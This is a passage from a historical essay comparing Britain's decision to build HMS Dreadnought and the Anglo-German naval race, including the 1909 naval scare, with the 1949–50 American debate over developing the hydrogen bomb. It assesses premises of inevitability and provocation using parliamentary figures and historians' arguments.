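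### The historians' dispute

Historians disagree about which enemy Fisher had in mind and whether he wanted the battleship at all. In *From the Dreadnought to Scapa Flow* (1961–70), Arthur Marder argued that the Admiralty already saw Germany as the main threat, and that Dreadnought was a way to meet it. Other powers were planning similar ships, and British yards could build them faster and more cheaply than anyone else. On this view, other navies would have built such a ship anyway, and that was why the Admiralty decided to build it. Marder knew the Admiralty's papers better than any earlier scholar. As Ross notes, he also published letters in which Fisher doubted that battleships had a future, and those letters later helped Marder's critics.

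Jon Sumida, whose main book on the subject appeared in 1989, argued that Fisher wanted a cheaper kind of navy because Britain could no longer afford enough modern ships of every kind to protect all its interests. In Nicholas Lambert's 1999 account of the strategy, submarines and torpedo boats would guard the waters around Britain, and squadrons of fast cruisers would protect the empire and its trade, mainly against France and Russia. The cruisers would rely on new aiming equipment to hit enemies from beyond the range of effective return fire. *Righting the Scholarship* (2015) extends the financial argument by connecting the battlecruiser with the funding of old-age pensions in 1908.

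Charles Fairbanks disputed in 1991 that the new battleship was inevitable. In his account, Britain built Dreadnought and Invincible because it wanted better gunnery and fewer types of gun and ammunition, and because it had to deal with French cruisers that could raid its shipping. He considered Dreadnought a by-product of a failed attempt to replace battleships. Ross agrees that Britain wasn't simply reacting to others, but thinks Fairbanks was wrong to dismiss foreign competition altogether, given the articles by Cuniberti and Poundstone.

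Seligmann has led the reply to Sumida and Lambert. He argues that British intelligence had such a low opinion of the French and Russian fleets that the Admiralty was free to think about Germany well before 1906. In September 1900 the Director of Naval Intelligence, Reginald Custance, called the Russian navy "an artificial production" that could not stand a long war at sea. The Admiralty also feared that Germany would arm its fast passenger liners and use them against British merchant ships. Seligmann (2016), *Germany's Ocean Greyhounds and the Royal Navy's First Battle Cruisers*, argues that this fear helped shape British naval policy.

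In *Naval History by Conspiracy Theory*, Seligmann also accuses his opponents of dismissing inconvenient documents as a smokescreen and explaining the lack of better ones by saying that the Admiralty destroyed them. Seligmann and Morgan-Owen, in *Evolution or Revolution?*, say that historians should judge the Admiralty by what it did, not by what Fisher may have been thinking. That seems fair, but the Admiralty's orders are mixed evidence. In 1905–06 it ordered three fast cruisers and one battleship, as Sumida and Lambert would expect, but in each of the next two years it ordered three battleships and no cruisers.

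Ross attributes the change to Fisher's own mistake. Fisher had Dreadnought built so quickly that she was ready about two years before any of the Invincibles. When the Admiralty had to choose its next ships, Dreadnought was the only new design it could test, and she was already popular with the public. Fisher had promoted her so hard that he couldn't easily ask for something else. Lindgren (2013), in *The Genesis of a Cruiser Navy*, likewise treats the cruisers as central, and traces all the navy's first all-big-gun ships back to the large cruisers of the 1880s and 1890s.

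Sumida, Lambert and Fairbanks have the better case on Dreadnought's origins, since the budget and Fisher's papers support them. Seligmann argues persuasively that Germany mattered to the Admiralty as a whole, but fearing Germany in general is different from believing it was about to build a dreadnought. The threat from German armed liners was a reason to build fast cruisers, not a new battleship. None of these historians identifies a report to the Admiralty that a German dreadnought was coming, and Brooks thinks Fisher's policy relied on inaccurate intelligence.

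### How long Britain could have waited

Building dates are a better guide than Fisher's motives to whether another navy would have built the new battleship first. A rival might have been about to build one even if Fisher had not been thinking about that possibility.

The first foreign dreadnought to enter service was German, in October 1909, nearly three years after Dreadnought. Germany began building her in July 1907, well after learning of the British ship. Assuming that Germany would have started on the same day without that news is generous to the view that such ships were inevitable. Even on that assumption, Britain could have laid its first keel in October 1907, two years later than it did, and been ready at the same time as Germany by building at its normal two-year pace. If Britain could have matched Dreadnought's 14 months, it could have waited until August 1908. If Michigan is used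 for comparison instead of the German ship, the dates become January and November 1908.

Britain could probably have waited at least two years, and perhaps three, before building Dreadnought. Two is the safer figure, because White may have been right that the 14-month schedule was a one-off. The margin would have been smaller if the Admiralty had insisted on waiting until a rival had laid a keel. Germany took 27 months to finish its ship, so a British yard working at the normal pace would have had only three months to spare.

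Britain would also have had to keep a design ready and continue developing the equipment, since the gun mountings on its new ships had taken several years to develop. The Admiralty might not have been content just to match the first foreign ship, although Britain could build several at once.

Waiting would have had other drawbacks. The Admiralty's policy at the end of 1905 was to order four large armoured ships a year, so it might have bought eight more ships of the older kinds in two years. Ross points out that the obvious choice was more Lord Nelsons. It would have made little sense to order such slow ships while building the Invincibles, so Britain would have had to hold back its new cruisers as well.

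The Admiralty could instead have paused battleship orders. Ross thinks Britain was far enough ahead to do this safely, but its shipyards needed regular orders to keep their workers and equipment. A pause would also have been politically difficult. When the government dropped a single battleship from its programme in July 1906, there was an outcry in both houses of Parliament.

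## What Britain gained and lost by going first, 1906–1914

Dreadnought gave Britain a head start of nearly three years, and Britain still led Germany in the new ships when war broke out in August 1914. But German spending on new warships more than doubled in the four years after 1905–06, so Britain's going first probably made its rival work harder. Britain lost less on its old fleet than critics feared, mainly because its lead in recent battleships had always been smaller than its lead in old ones.

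### How Germany responded

Germany's naval challenge to Britain began before Dreadnought. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the Imperial Naval Office from 1897, wanted a fleet about two-thirds the size of Britain's. In 1898 the Reichstag, the German parliament, passed a naval law that committed the country to building battleships, and in 1900 it passed a second that greatly enlarged the programme. Seligmann (2016) explains in *Was the Anglo-German Naval Race a Mirage* that Tirpitz calculated that if Germany had 60 battleships, Britain would need at least 90 to be certain of winning, and could neither pay for them nor find the crews. Skold counts 39 British capital ships (the largest warships, by which navies measured their strength) in 1898, and only eight German ones.

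British ships influenced the design of the first German dreadnoughts. In January 1905 Wilhelm II, the German emperor, approved a battleship with four 11-inch guns and many 8.2-inch ones. German officials then learned what Britain's Lord Nelson class would carry and heard that the next class would be stronger, so their designers started again. In March Wilhelm approved a version with eight 11-inch guns, and by October the design had twelve.

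Wilhelm therefore accepted a uniform heavy battery in the same month that Fisher's committee reported, when Germany could have known little about Dreadnought except that something bigger was coming. This counts against Brooks's view that Germany would not consider more than four heavy guns until it heard about the British ship. It also supports Nottelmann's view that the Lord Nelson class provoked the first German designs.

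The redesign delayed Germany's first ship, which was due to be started in 1906, until the middle of 1907. By then Britain had ordered seven dreadnoughts and battlecruisers. The four German ships, Nassau, Westfalen, Rheinland and Posen, entered service in 1909 and 1910. They had two more heavy guns than Dreadnought but could fire no more of them to one side, because their piston engines took up so much room that the designers had to spread the turrets around the edges of the ship. The German navy had rejected turbines largely because Parsons's company wanted a royalty of a million marks on each engine.

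Tirpitz had hoped that the 1906 naval law would add six battleships and six large cruisers to the programme. He dropped the battleships because the Reichstag resisted higher spending, and got the cruisers and 48 torpedo boats. The Reichstag also paid to make the battleships already in the programme much bigger. A 1908 law raised the building rate from three large ships a year to four for the next four years. The last law, in June 1912, added three battleships.

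Dreadnoughts also forced Germany to widen the Kaiser Wilhelm Canal, now called the Kiel Canal, which let its warships move between the Baltic and the North Sea without going around Denmark. In 1904 German designers had preferred one battleship design to a more heavily armed one partly because the more heavily armed ship would not fit through the canal. The enlarged canal did not open until June 1914. Germany had to enlarge its docks too, and many of the slipways on which it had built battleships were now too small.

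Much of this expense probably does not appear in German naval budgets. Winston Churchill, who became the minister in charge of the Admiralty in 1911, told Parliament that Germany's interior ministry paid for some large works of a kind that the British navy had to fund itself (Hansard, 28 March 1912). Britain had similar problems with its docks. Even in July 1912, only three docks on its east coast, which faced Germany, could take a dreadnought.

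### Whether Dreadnought made Germany try harder

Reginald McKenna, Churchill's predecessor, told Parliament how much both countries spent each year on new warships and their guns. The table shows some of his figures, taken from Hansard for 22 March 1911. The last two rows were forecasts.

| Budget year | Britain (£ million) | Germany (£ million) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1898–99 | 8.07 | 2.57 | 3.1 |
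| 1901–02 | 10.33 | 4.65 | 2.2 |
| 1904–05 | 12.96 | 4.28 | 3.0 |
| 1905–06 | 11.37 | 4.72 | 2.4 |
| 1906–07 | 10.49 | 5.17 | 2.0 |
| 1908–09 | 8.52 | 7.80 | 1.1 |
| 1909–10 | 11.08 | 10.18 | 1.1 |
| 1910–11 | 14.74 | 11.39 | 1.3 |
| 1911–12 | 17.56 | 11.72 | 1.5 |

McKenna's totals for the three years from 1908–09 (Hansard, 13 March 1911) agree with the table to within one per cent.

German spending barely changed between 1901–02 and 1905–06. If it had then kept growing at the average rate of the six years up to 1904–05, it would have reached about £7.1 million in 1910–11. The actual figure was £11.4 million, so about 60 per cent of the increase since 1904–05 was above the earlier trend.

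Dreadnought can't account for all of Germany's extra naval spending. The Reichstag passed the 1906 law soon after an international crisis over Morocco had turned German opinion against Britain and France. The 1908 law paid for more ships as well as more expensive ones. British cuts may also have encouraged Germany. The British government had hired Fisher to save money, and it used the head start to cut spending on new warships by a third between 1904–05 and 1908–09. If it had kept spending at the 1904–05 level, it would still have outspent Germany by about 1.7 to 1 in 1908–09, instead of 1.1 to 1.

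Still, the British ship clearly affected German decisions. The German naval attaché in London reported early in 1905 that a new class was coming, and by the autumn Tirpitz had decided to match it. He thought the British had made an expensive mistake and would realise it if Germany was not deterred. If Fisher hoped to make his rivals hesitate, he delayed Germany by about a year, and a much larger German effort followed.

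Ross summarises Brooks's argument that Britain should have taken one more modest step with the older type, which would have postponed the escalation without endangering the country. Even if that was impractical once Britain had ordered the Invincibles, Brooks is probably right that going first provoked Germany. Germany would have gone on building battleships under the laws of 1898 and 1900 whatever Britain did, but it might well have built cheaper ones for a few more years. The premise that going first does not provoke a rival is only partly right, because Germany started later but then worked harder.

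### What the old fleet was still worth

Admiral Sir Frederick Richards, First Sea Lord in the 1890s, complained that the Admiralty had in effect scrapped the whole British fleet at the height of its efficiency. Others disliked the new ship's price or the way Fisher had introduced it. White, the former chief designer, objected to the secrecy, arguing that Britain could not hide so large a ship from foreign professionals and that the policy mainly kept the British public ignorant. James Thursfield of *The Times*, who usually supported Fisher, also wanted a full public discussion before the navy spent any more. Lord Brassey's *Naval Annual* had pointed out in 1905 that three medium-sized battleships cost the same as two large ones and carried more guns between them.

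Richards's complaint is the one that bears on the write-off premise, and it can be checked against ship numbers. The table counts battleships and battlecruisers completed since the start of 1899. The totals for 1905 and 1912 come from Hansard for 24 July 1912 and are divided here into old and new types. Five of the British battleships completed after 1905, and six of the German ones, were still pre-dreadnoughts. The count of new ships for 1914 comes from 1914-1918-online's *Dreadnought, HMS* (2016), and the counts of new ships for 1908 and 1910 follow from the dates they entered service.

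| Date | Old, Britain | Old, Germany | Ratio | New, Britain | New, Germany | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 1905 | 27 | 14 | 1.9 | 0 | 0 | – |
| End of 1908 | 32 | 20 | 1.6 | 3 | 0 | – |
| End of 1910 | 32 | 20 | 1.6 | 10 | 5 | 2.0 |
| July 1912 | 32 | 20 | 1.6 | 18 | 11 | 1.6 |
| August 1914 | 32 | 20 | 1.6 | 29 | 17 | 1.7 |

Skold also gives a ratio of 2 to 1 for 1910, but 1.48 to 1 for 1914, which would fit 31 British ships and 21 German ones. Germany did not have 21 until after the war began, so 1.7 to 1 is the better figure for August 1914.

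*Jane's Fighting Ships* rated Dreadnought as equal to two or three ordinary battleships. If three old ships are counted as one new one, Britain's lead in old and new ships combined was 2.0 to 1 at the end of 1908, 1.8 in 1910, 1.6 in 1912 and 1.7 in 1914. Counting two old ships as one new one gives almost the same figures. By 1912 the relative value of the old ships made no real difference, because Britain led by about 1.6 to 1 in both kinds.

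Britain did lose the use of its older ships, which the table leaves out. At least 22 of the 49 first-class battleships it had in 1904 dated from before 1899, and these alone outnumbered all of Germany's first-class battleships. Richards was right that they had been a large part of British superiority. But all of them would have been more than 15 years old by 1914, and Britain's lead was already shrinking towards the narrower ratio at which the two countries had recently been building.

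The old ships could also still do useful work. Britain sent pre-dreadnoughts to attack the Turkish forts at the Dardanelles in 1915, which left nearly all its dreadnoughts free to watch Germany. Germany still had six pre-dreadnoughts in its line at Jutland in 1916, the one great fleet battle of the war. They were slow and badly outgunned, so the old ships had kept little of their value for fleet battles, which navies had built them to fight.

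Germany had write-offs too. Its last five pre-dreadnoughts were already out of date when it completed them between 1906 and 1908, and it had to replace docks and slipways, widen the Kiel Canal and wait a year for a new design. On these numbers, the write-off premise holds up better than Richards expected. Britain gave up a large advantage in ageing ships, and for about three years it had the only dreadnoughts in Europe. No war came in those years, so Britain never used this advantage when it was greatest.

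### The naval scare of 1909

In early 1909 the British government received reports that Germany had secretly ordered dreadnoughts ahead of its published timetable. According to Seligmann's *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare* (2010), the Admiralty had expected Germany to have no more than 13 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers by the spring of 1912, when Britain would have 18. Now it feared that Germany would have 17, and possibly 21.

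The Admiralty had worried about German industry for several years. Philip Dumas, the British naval attaché in Berlin, toured Germany's shipyards in 1906 and estimated that they could build nine of the largest battleships and three battlecruisers in two years and nine months. Guns and their mountings took longer to make than hulls, so the Admiralty also watched the Krupp works at Essen, Germany's main supplier of heavy guns.

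H. H. Mulliner, who managed a British arms company, warned in 1906 that Krupp was expanding. Because Mulliner's firm would profit from a British response, the Admiralty wanted confirmation from an unprejudiced source, and its own attachés provided it. In July 1908 the Director of Naval Intelligence, Captain Slade, concluded that Germany would be able to lay down eight or nine battleships a year. Two months earlier the Admiralty had estimated that Britain could lay down at most six.

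Germany was able to build that many ships, and there were signs that it intended to. In October 1908 a Berlin newspaper reported that the navy had already assigned two battleships not due to be ordered until April 1909. Dumas's successor, Herbert Heath, confirmed the story and soon reported that shipyards were collecting material.

The Admiralty then turned to Trevor Dawson, a former naval officer who worked for the arms firm Vickers. In February 1909 Dawson went to the Schichau yard in Danzig. The yard refused to let him in, so he walked out onto the ice in front of it. From there he saw the beginnings of a large battleship on a slipway that had recently held a small cruiser. He also learned that Krupp was buying 1,020 tons of nickel, a metal used in armour and heavy guns, for the second half of 1909. The main British arms firms together used about that much in a whole year.

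McKenna had come to the Admiralty in 1908 to hold down spending, but these reports led him to ask for six dreadnoughts in the 1909 budget, and later for eight. David Lloyd George, the finance minister, dismissed the evidence as "contractors' gossip", and Churchill, who was not yet at the Admiralty, also opposed the larger programme. The admirals on the Board threatened to resign together. Campaigners outside the government adopted the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait".

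The government ordered four ships and in July committed itself to another four, meeting the demand for eight. Britain had ordered only two the year before. New Zealand and Australia each paid for a battlecruiser as well. The extra cost contributed directly to Lloyd George's "People's Budget" of 1909, which raised taxes and set off a constitutional crisis.

Some of the intelligence was correct. Tirpitz admitted to the Reichstag in March 1909 that he had promised two ships to their builders early, the battleship Oldenburg and the battlecruiser Goeben. He said he had done it to get a better price and still expected delivery 36 months after the official contract date. Neither ship was finished early. In the spring of 1912 Germany had ten dreadnoughts and battlecruisers, three fewer than the Admiralty had expected before the scare began.

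The Admiralty wrongly assumed that German ships begun early would be finished early. German yards took 36 to 40 months to complete a large ship, partly because the navy kept changing the designs and partly because one group of companies made nearly all the armour and delivered it late. British observers saw the impressive factories but not these delays.

Seligmann makes a good case that the Admiralty believed its own figures in 1909, although historians such as Lambert have suspected it of exploiting the German threat to get money. McKenna risked his career over the figures, an admiral repeated them in a private letter to a colleague, and an internal Admiralty publication still treated the early contracts as fact in 1913. Gerald Spicer, a Foreign Office clerk, thought the important question was what Germany could do if it needed to, rather than what it said it had done or meant to do. That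 was a reasonable precaution, but it made the British programme depend on estimates of German capacity that were much too high.

Almost everyone in the argument counted only the new ships. If Germany had really had 21 dreadnoughts to Britain's 18, the two fleets would still have been about equal, counting three recent pre-dreadnoughts as one dreadnought. Equality would have been dangerous for Britain, which depended on imported food, but it was not the German superiority the headline figures implied. With the ten dreadnoughts Germany actually had, Britain would have led by 1.7 to 1. Britain was in more danger of wasting its head start than of being overtaken in secret, because it had cut its orders to two ships in 1908 just as Germany increased its orders to four.

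### The margin in 1914 and what it cost

After the scare, Britain built better ships as well as more of them. Its "super-dreadnoughts", the first of which entered service in 1912, had 13.5-inch guns and made Dreadnought herself look out of date. As in 1905, Britain had made its existing battleships less valuable, this time when it had more dreadnoughts than any other country. Seligmann argues that Tirpitz had wanted a race in numbers only, and that Britain responded by competing on quality too, which drove up the price of every ship. By August 1914 Britain had ordered 32 dreadnought battleships, not counting battlecruisers.

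Germany found this hard to afford. It had financed much of its military expansion by borrowing, and Skold calculates that its national debt doubled between 1898 and 1914. The navy received 66 per cent of the increase in German military spending in 1911, but only 9 per cent in 1912 and 2 per cent in 1913, as the army took priority. Even so, Churchill told Parliament in February 1914 that German naval construction had not slowed (Hansard for 12 February 1914).

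Britain also paid a good deal for its lead. Skold puts the British naval budget at £22.3 million in 1898 and £51.6 million in 1914, a rise from about 1.2 to about 2 per cent of national income. Churchill's figures for 1911–12 imply a total of about £44 million, which is consistent with this. For a fairer comparison with Germany, he subtracted about £8 million for pensions, works loans, the higher cost of volunteer crews and other items that Germany either did not have or paid for elsewhere. The comparable figures were then £36.25 million for Britain and £21.5 million for Germany, a ratio of 1.7 to 1, much the same as the ratio in dreadnoughts two years later.

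Britain's finances held up despite the cost. Its debt was far larger than Germany's but fell from 34 to 28 per cent of national income between 1898 and 1914.

In 1912 Churchill replaced the two-power standard with a narrower margin of 60 per cent more dreadnoughts than Germany. A member of Parliament complained the next year that the two countries were spending immense sums that "leave us relatively in the same position", though he thought that the German naval authorities had accepted Churchill's ratio (Hansard for 28 March 1913). Tirpitz never formally agreed to it. Any informal understanding came after 14 years of competition and left Germany with roughly the two-thirds fleet that he had originally wanted.

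Germany never came close to controlling the North Sea, so Skold considers the race a British victory, but a qualified one. The naval rivalry helped push Britain towards France and Russia and made it more likely to fight on their side, although the First World War began in the Balkans and Britain had reasons to join it that were unrelated to battleships. Because the rivalry began in 1898, before Dreadnought was built, the ship was only a small part of the cause. Britain's larger fleet kept the German fleet in port for most of the war, but it did not deter Germany from invading Belgium and France in August 1914.

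## The case for and against the hydrogen bomb, October 1949 to January 1950

Fear of a rival was at most one of Fisher's reasons for building Dreadnought, but it was the main American reason for pursuing the hydrogen bomb. Before the Soviet Union tested its first fission bomb, almost nobody in the United States was working on the larger weapon. Edward Teller, a physicist who had promoted the idea since 1942, recalled that three senior physicists had spent a combined eleven months on it from 1947 to 1949 (cited in Galison and Bernstein 1989, *In Any Light*). On 23 August 1949, six days before the Soviet test, he put the hydrogen bomb last on a list of topics for a meeting at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed American nuclear weapons.

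On 5 October Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, urged his colleagues to make "a quantum jump". He wanted the country to put as much talent and money into the hydrogen bomb, if necessary, as it had into the first atomic bombs. He also made sure that McMahon and Truman saw the proposal.

Ernest Lawrence, who directed the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley, and his colleague Luis Alvarez had reached the same view independently. On 10 October they told McMahon they feared that the Soviet Union was giving the hydrogen bomb top priority. They feared this partly because the Soviet physicist Pyotr Kapitza was an authority on the light elements, and partly because the Soviets would struggle to match American production of fission bombs and so had a strong incentive to get the hydrogen bomb first. A week later McMahon repeated the warning to the Commission.

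Huntington later described the same incentive for weaker rivals in general. The incentive was a good reason to suspect a Soviet programme but not evidence that one existed.

### What the scientific advisers recommended

The Commission asked the GAC for advice, and eight of the GAC's nine members met in Washington from 28 to 30 October. The absent member, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, had written to Oppenheimer that he disliked the prospect of a huge effort on the bomb but could not conclude that the country should not make it.

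The General Advisory Committee (1949) began by describing how the weapon might work. A fission bomb would ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that is plentiful and cheap. Deuterium is hard to ignite, so the designers would almost certainly need some tritium, a still heavier form that ignites more easily but has to be made in a reactor. Adding more deuterium would make a bigger explosion, limited only by what an aircraft could carry, and a ship could carry far more. Only exploding a real device would show whether a design worked, and the designers might need many tests. Even so, the members thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years.

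None of the GAC's members would endorse developing the hydrogen bomb at high priority. They recommended studying how to make more material for fission bombs and doing more work on battlefield fission weapons. They also strongly supported the "booster", subject to a test planned for 1951. According to *Memorandum on the History of Thermonuclear Program*, this was a fission bomb that set off a fusion reaction in a moderate amount of deuterium and tritium, which in turn made the fission explosion more powerful. The GAC was therefore willing to use fusion to improve America's existing weapon, but not to develop the hydrogen bomb that might replace it.

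The members split over what the United States should promise. Oppenheimer, James Conant (the president of Harvard), Lee DuBridge, Cyril Smith, Hartley Rowe and Oliver Buckley signed the majority annex, which said the bomb "should never be produced" because its danger to mankind wholly outweighed any military advantage. They argued that using it would mean deciding to kill a vast number of civilians, and that it might become a weapon of genocide. They thought it by no means certain that the Soviets would have one within a decade. If the Soviets did use one, they argued, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs as with a hydrogen bomb. They also thought the United States could set an example of limiting war by holding back.

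The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi signed the minority annex. They used even stronger moral language, calling the bomb "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". They wanted Truman to say that starting such a programme was wrong and, at the same time, to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build the weapon. They thought the United States could probably detect a test by a country that broke the pledge, even without inspectors.

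Both groups opposed an all-out programme and thought that fission bombs were enough for retaliation. The majority wanted the United States to commit itself not to develop the weapon even if the Soviet Union refused to renounce it, whereas Fermi and Rabi wanted the commitment to depend on the Soviet reply. Fermi and Rabi's annex does not spell out this condition, but the main report, which all eight members approved, does.

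Neither position was fully worked out. The majority said the bomb should "never" be produced, but added that mankind would be better off without a demonstration of it until world opinion changed, which leaves some doubt about how permanent they meant the ban to be. Galison and Bernstein point out that Fermi and Rabi's condition implied that America would need the bomb if the Soviets built one, but that Fermi and Rabi never explained why. If fission bombs were an adequate reply to a hydrogen bomb, a Soviet refusal should not have mattered much.

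Several members had also changed their minds quickly. The GAC had supported slow work on the weapon since 1947. On 21 October Oppenheimer still thought it would be folly to oppose exploring it, although he disliked relying on it to save the country. Nine days later he signed the majority annex. He and others later credited the change to Conant's firm opposition.

### Soviet ability and Soviet intentions

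The Atomic Energy Commission split three to two. Lilienthal, its chairman, sent the commissioners' views to the White House on 9 November (Lilienthal, 1949, *Chairman of the United States Atomic Energy Commission (Lilienthal) to President Truman*). He, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth advised against developing the bomb at that time. Strauss and Gordon Dean wanted the government first to approach the Soviets in secret about controlling weapons of mass destruction. If that failed or looked hopeless, they favoured developing the bomb, provided the military agreed.

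Supporters of the bomb replied over the next two weeks. McMahon answered the scientists point by point on 21 November in *Chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (McMahon) to President Truman*. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) gave their position two days later. Strauss (1949) set out his premises and conclusions on 25 November in *Letter to President Harry S Truman*.

The table compares what they all thought about timing.

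| Source | When the United States could have the bomb | When the Soviet Union could have it |
|---|---|---|
| General Advisory Committee | Better than even chance within five years | Not certain within ten years (majority) |
| Lilienthal, for all five commissioners | Probably three years at least | In about the time America would need |
| McMahon | Perhaps early 1952 | Perhaps within three years, two years or less |
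| Joint Chiefs of Staff | No date given | No date given, but possibly within its ability |
| Strauss | About two years | Work may already be well along |

The bomb's opponents gave longer estimates than its supporters did. The commissioners, who disagreed about what to do but agreed on the technical facts, gave estimates in between.

Everyone had reasonable grounds for thinking that the Soviets could build the weapon. They had just made a fission bomb, which a hydrogen bomb needs as its trigger, and the basic principle was widely known. But these Americans were guessing about whether the Soviets intended to build it. The declassified texts of these documents cite no report of an actual Soviet project, and McMahon's evidence was circumstantial. He mentioned Kapitza, the prestige that the Soviets would gain by being first, and German scientists in Russia who had studied reactors suitable for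 making tritium. Soviet physicists were in fact already working on designs.

McMahon had a stronger argument when he attacked the GAC's confidence that there was plenty of time. American and British intelligence had expected the Soviet fission bomb three years later than it came. Some of the scientists who now said a Soviet hydrogen bomb might be a decade away had correctly warned in 1945 that the Soviets would soon have an atomic bomb.

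John Manley, the associate director of Los Alamos, told his staff in October that American ignorance of Soviet work was "so nearly complete" that they should stop assuming any timetable for it. This ignorance was a good reason to prepare for an early Soviet bomb, but it was not evidence that one was coming.

A written exchange between Strauss and Smyth, which Galison and Bernstein quote, shows how the argument usually went. Strauss asked whether the Soviets could probably make the bomb and whether it was reasonable to assume they might try. Smyth answered yes to both. Strauss then asked whether the United States could safely go without one. Smyth wrote, "I don't know," and asked whether the country could bear the international situation it had partly caused.

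Participants in the debate moved from what the Soviets could do to what they might do, and then treated that possibility as enough to decide the matter. The Joint Chiefs of Staff went further, stating without giving reasons that an American decision not to develop the weapon would not prevent others from developing it. People on both sides had considered whether the Soviets could build the bomb, but its supporters largely assumed that the Soviets would build it whatever America did, an assumption that is the core of the inevitability premise.

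### The danger of being second

Supporters were most certain that the United States would be in danger if the Soviets got the hydrogen bomb first. Teller wrote on 13 October that if the Soviets demonstrated the bomb first, "our situation will be hopeless". The Joint Chiefs of Staff called sole Soviet possession "intolerable", and McMahon thought it would make catastrophe almost certain. In January 1950 the chemist Harold Urey said publicly that if only the Soviets had the weapon, they would probably tell the United States to surrender.

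The GAC replied that a country with a large stock of fission bombs could still do terrible damage in return. McMahon thought this inconsistent. He asked why anyone should object to the hydrogen bomb in particular if it was no more useful than existing weapons, and argued that if it was far more destructive, it would surely be decisive in war.

The opponents had a possible answer to that. If the existing bombs already threatened more damage than an enemy would accept, a bomb that could kill many more people might not be much better at preventing a war. But this argument applies only to what America could do to the Soviet Union. With a few hydrogen bombs, the Soviet Union could do far more damage to America than with a few fission bombs.

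McMahon also described how being second could lose a war. An attacker might drop half a dozen hydrogen bombs on the largest industrial areas, freeing hundreds of fission bombs for use against air and naval bases. The victim might then lose most of its ability to strike back. This is a much better argument than calling the situation intolerable, because it explains how the damage would come about. The GAC did not discuss whether American bombers would survive a surprise attack.

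However, the scenario required hundreds of fission bombs as well as the hydrogen bombs. The Soviet Union had about five fission bombs in 1950, so it could not have carried out such an attack for years.

Other supporters worried more about allied and public confidence than about battle. Dean thought that leaving the Soviets a "potential monopoly" might shake America's friends in Western Europe. According to Lilienthal's diary, General Omar Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said at the October meeting that the weapon's chief value was psychological. The Joint Chiefs argued in a longer paper of 13 January 1950 that having it would also reassure allies and the American public. These concerns mattered to an alliance that depended on American protection, but they fall far short of showing that the American position would have been hopeless without the weapon.

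Waiting was also riskier than it had been for Britain. The Admiralty could watch foreign shipyards, and a rival's battleship took years to build after its keel was laid. The commissioners expected to detect the first Soviet hydrogen explosion, but by then the Soviets would have a working device. If the United States began work only then and needed at least three years, the Soviets would be the only ones with the weapon for all that time. McMahon saw little use in a warning that late. The commissioners, including those opposed to the bomb, agreed that the country would have to act vigorously and immediately to be reasonably sure of keeping up with an all-out Soviet effort.

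The General Advisory Committee did not propose a research programme to shorten this delay. It wanted a new project to produce neutrons, which could have been used to make tritium, but the majority insisted that the project should not be seen as a step towards the hydrogen bomb. Waiting safely would have required more preparation than this.

### Whether an American programme would hurry the Soviets

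At lunch during the October meeting, Oppenheimer told Alvarez that if the United States built the bomb the Soviets would too, and that if it did not, they would not. This was the clearest denial in the debate of two premises, that a Soviet bomb was inevitable and that an American one would not provoke it. Alvarez was dismayed and went home to California.

The GAC's written case was more cautious. All eight members said they were reluctant to see the United States "take the initiative in precipitating this development". The majority argued only that an American programme would not deter the Soviets. They hoped restraint would set an example, but did not promise the Soviets would follow it. According to *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, opponents thought giving up the weapon was a necessary step towards persuading others to do the same.

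In November the commissioners agreed that American and Soviet programmes would intensify the arms race "in a new way". The GAC met again in early December and kept to its position. In a paper that the majority endorsed, Manley added that American work would inevitably help the Soviets make the bomb.

Supporters mostly argued that American restraint would not stop the Soviets. McMahon complained that opponents wrote as though the idea of a hydrogen bomb had never occurred to Soviet scientists. Strauss said that a "government of atheists" would not give up a weapon on moral grounds, and that the Kremlin would not believe an American promise. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, asked how anyone could persuade a paranoid adversary to disarm "by example". None of these arguments shows that an American programme would leave the pace of Soviet work unchanged.

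The supporters also disagreed about whether the Soviets would find out about the programme. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to classify any decision as a top military secret, and thought this should be possible. Karl Compton, who chaired the Defense Department's research board, also wanted Truman to keep the decision secret. McMahon thought secrecy was hopeless because the country would have to buy large amounts of lithium, build special reactors, ask Congress for money and bring famous physicists back to Los Alamos. The commissioners agreed that the programme could not stay secret.

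If McMahon and the commissioners were right, the Soviets would learn of the programme years before it produced a weapon, and would have that time to respond. The bomb's supporters never estimated how much faster the Soviets might then work, and they gave this premise less attention than any of the other three.

Smyth and Strauss disagreed about which choice would be easier to reverse. Lilienthal reported Smyth's view that a decision not to build the bomb could be reversed more easily than a decision to go ahead at full speed. Strauss feared that if America renounced the bomb and later started work on it, the Soviets might take the change as a sign of hostile intent. Smyth had the stronger argument about the weapon itself, because a large programme soon acquires money, laboratories and military plans that make it hard to stop. But Strauss was right that a public promise not to build it would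 make changing course more dangerous.

### What the bomb would do to America's lead

The commissioners agreed that the Soviet Union could probably develop a hydrogen bomb in a time comparable to America's. They also agreed that the weapon might make the United States more vulnerable than Russia, because ships could deliver very large bombs that aircraft could not carry, and that by 1956 the United States might not be able to destroy a much larger area by building hydrogen bombs than by continuing to make fission bombs.

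Together, these points describe the problem of saturation. America would gain little that it did not already have, and its rival might soon have the same thing. The commissioners listed the points but did not combine them in this way.

McMahon estimated that a hydrogen bomb that destroyed 150 square miles would equal about 23 existing fission bombs, and that one that destroyed 1,000 square miles would equal about 143. The United States had 170 fission bombs in 1949, so by his estimate seven or eight of the smaller hydrogen bombs, or one or two of the larger, could have destroyed about as much as the whole American stockpile.

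By the same figures, America seems to have had less use for such a bomb. McMahon put Moscow's area at about 120 square miles and Leningrad's at about 110. At his rate, about 35 fission bombs, roughly a fifth of the 1949 stockpile, would have covered both cities, assuming that every bomb arrived and landed in the right place. Opponents said only two or three Soviet cities were big enough to need a hydrogen bomb.

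McMahon replied that Soviet cities were growing, that a hydrogen bomb could miss by ten miles and still destroy its target, and that it might also destroy oil fields, armies, fleets and groups of airfields. Some of this was reasonable, but Robert LeBaron, who chaired the committee linking the Pentagon and the Commission, admitted in mid-November that military analysts had not yet thought deeply about how to use the weapon.

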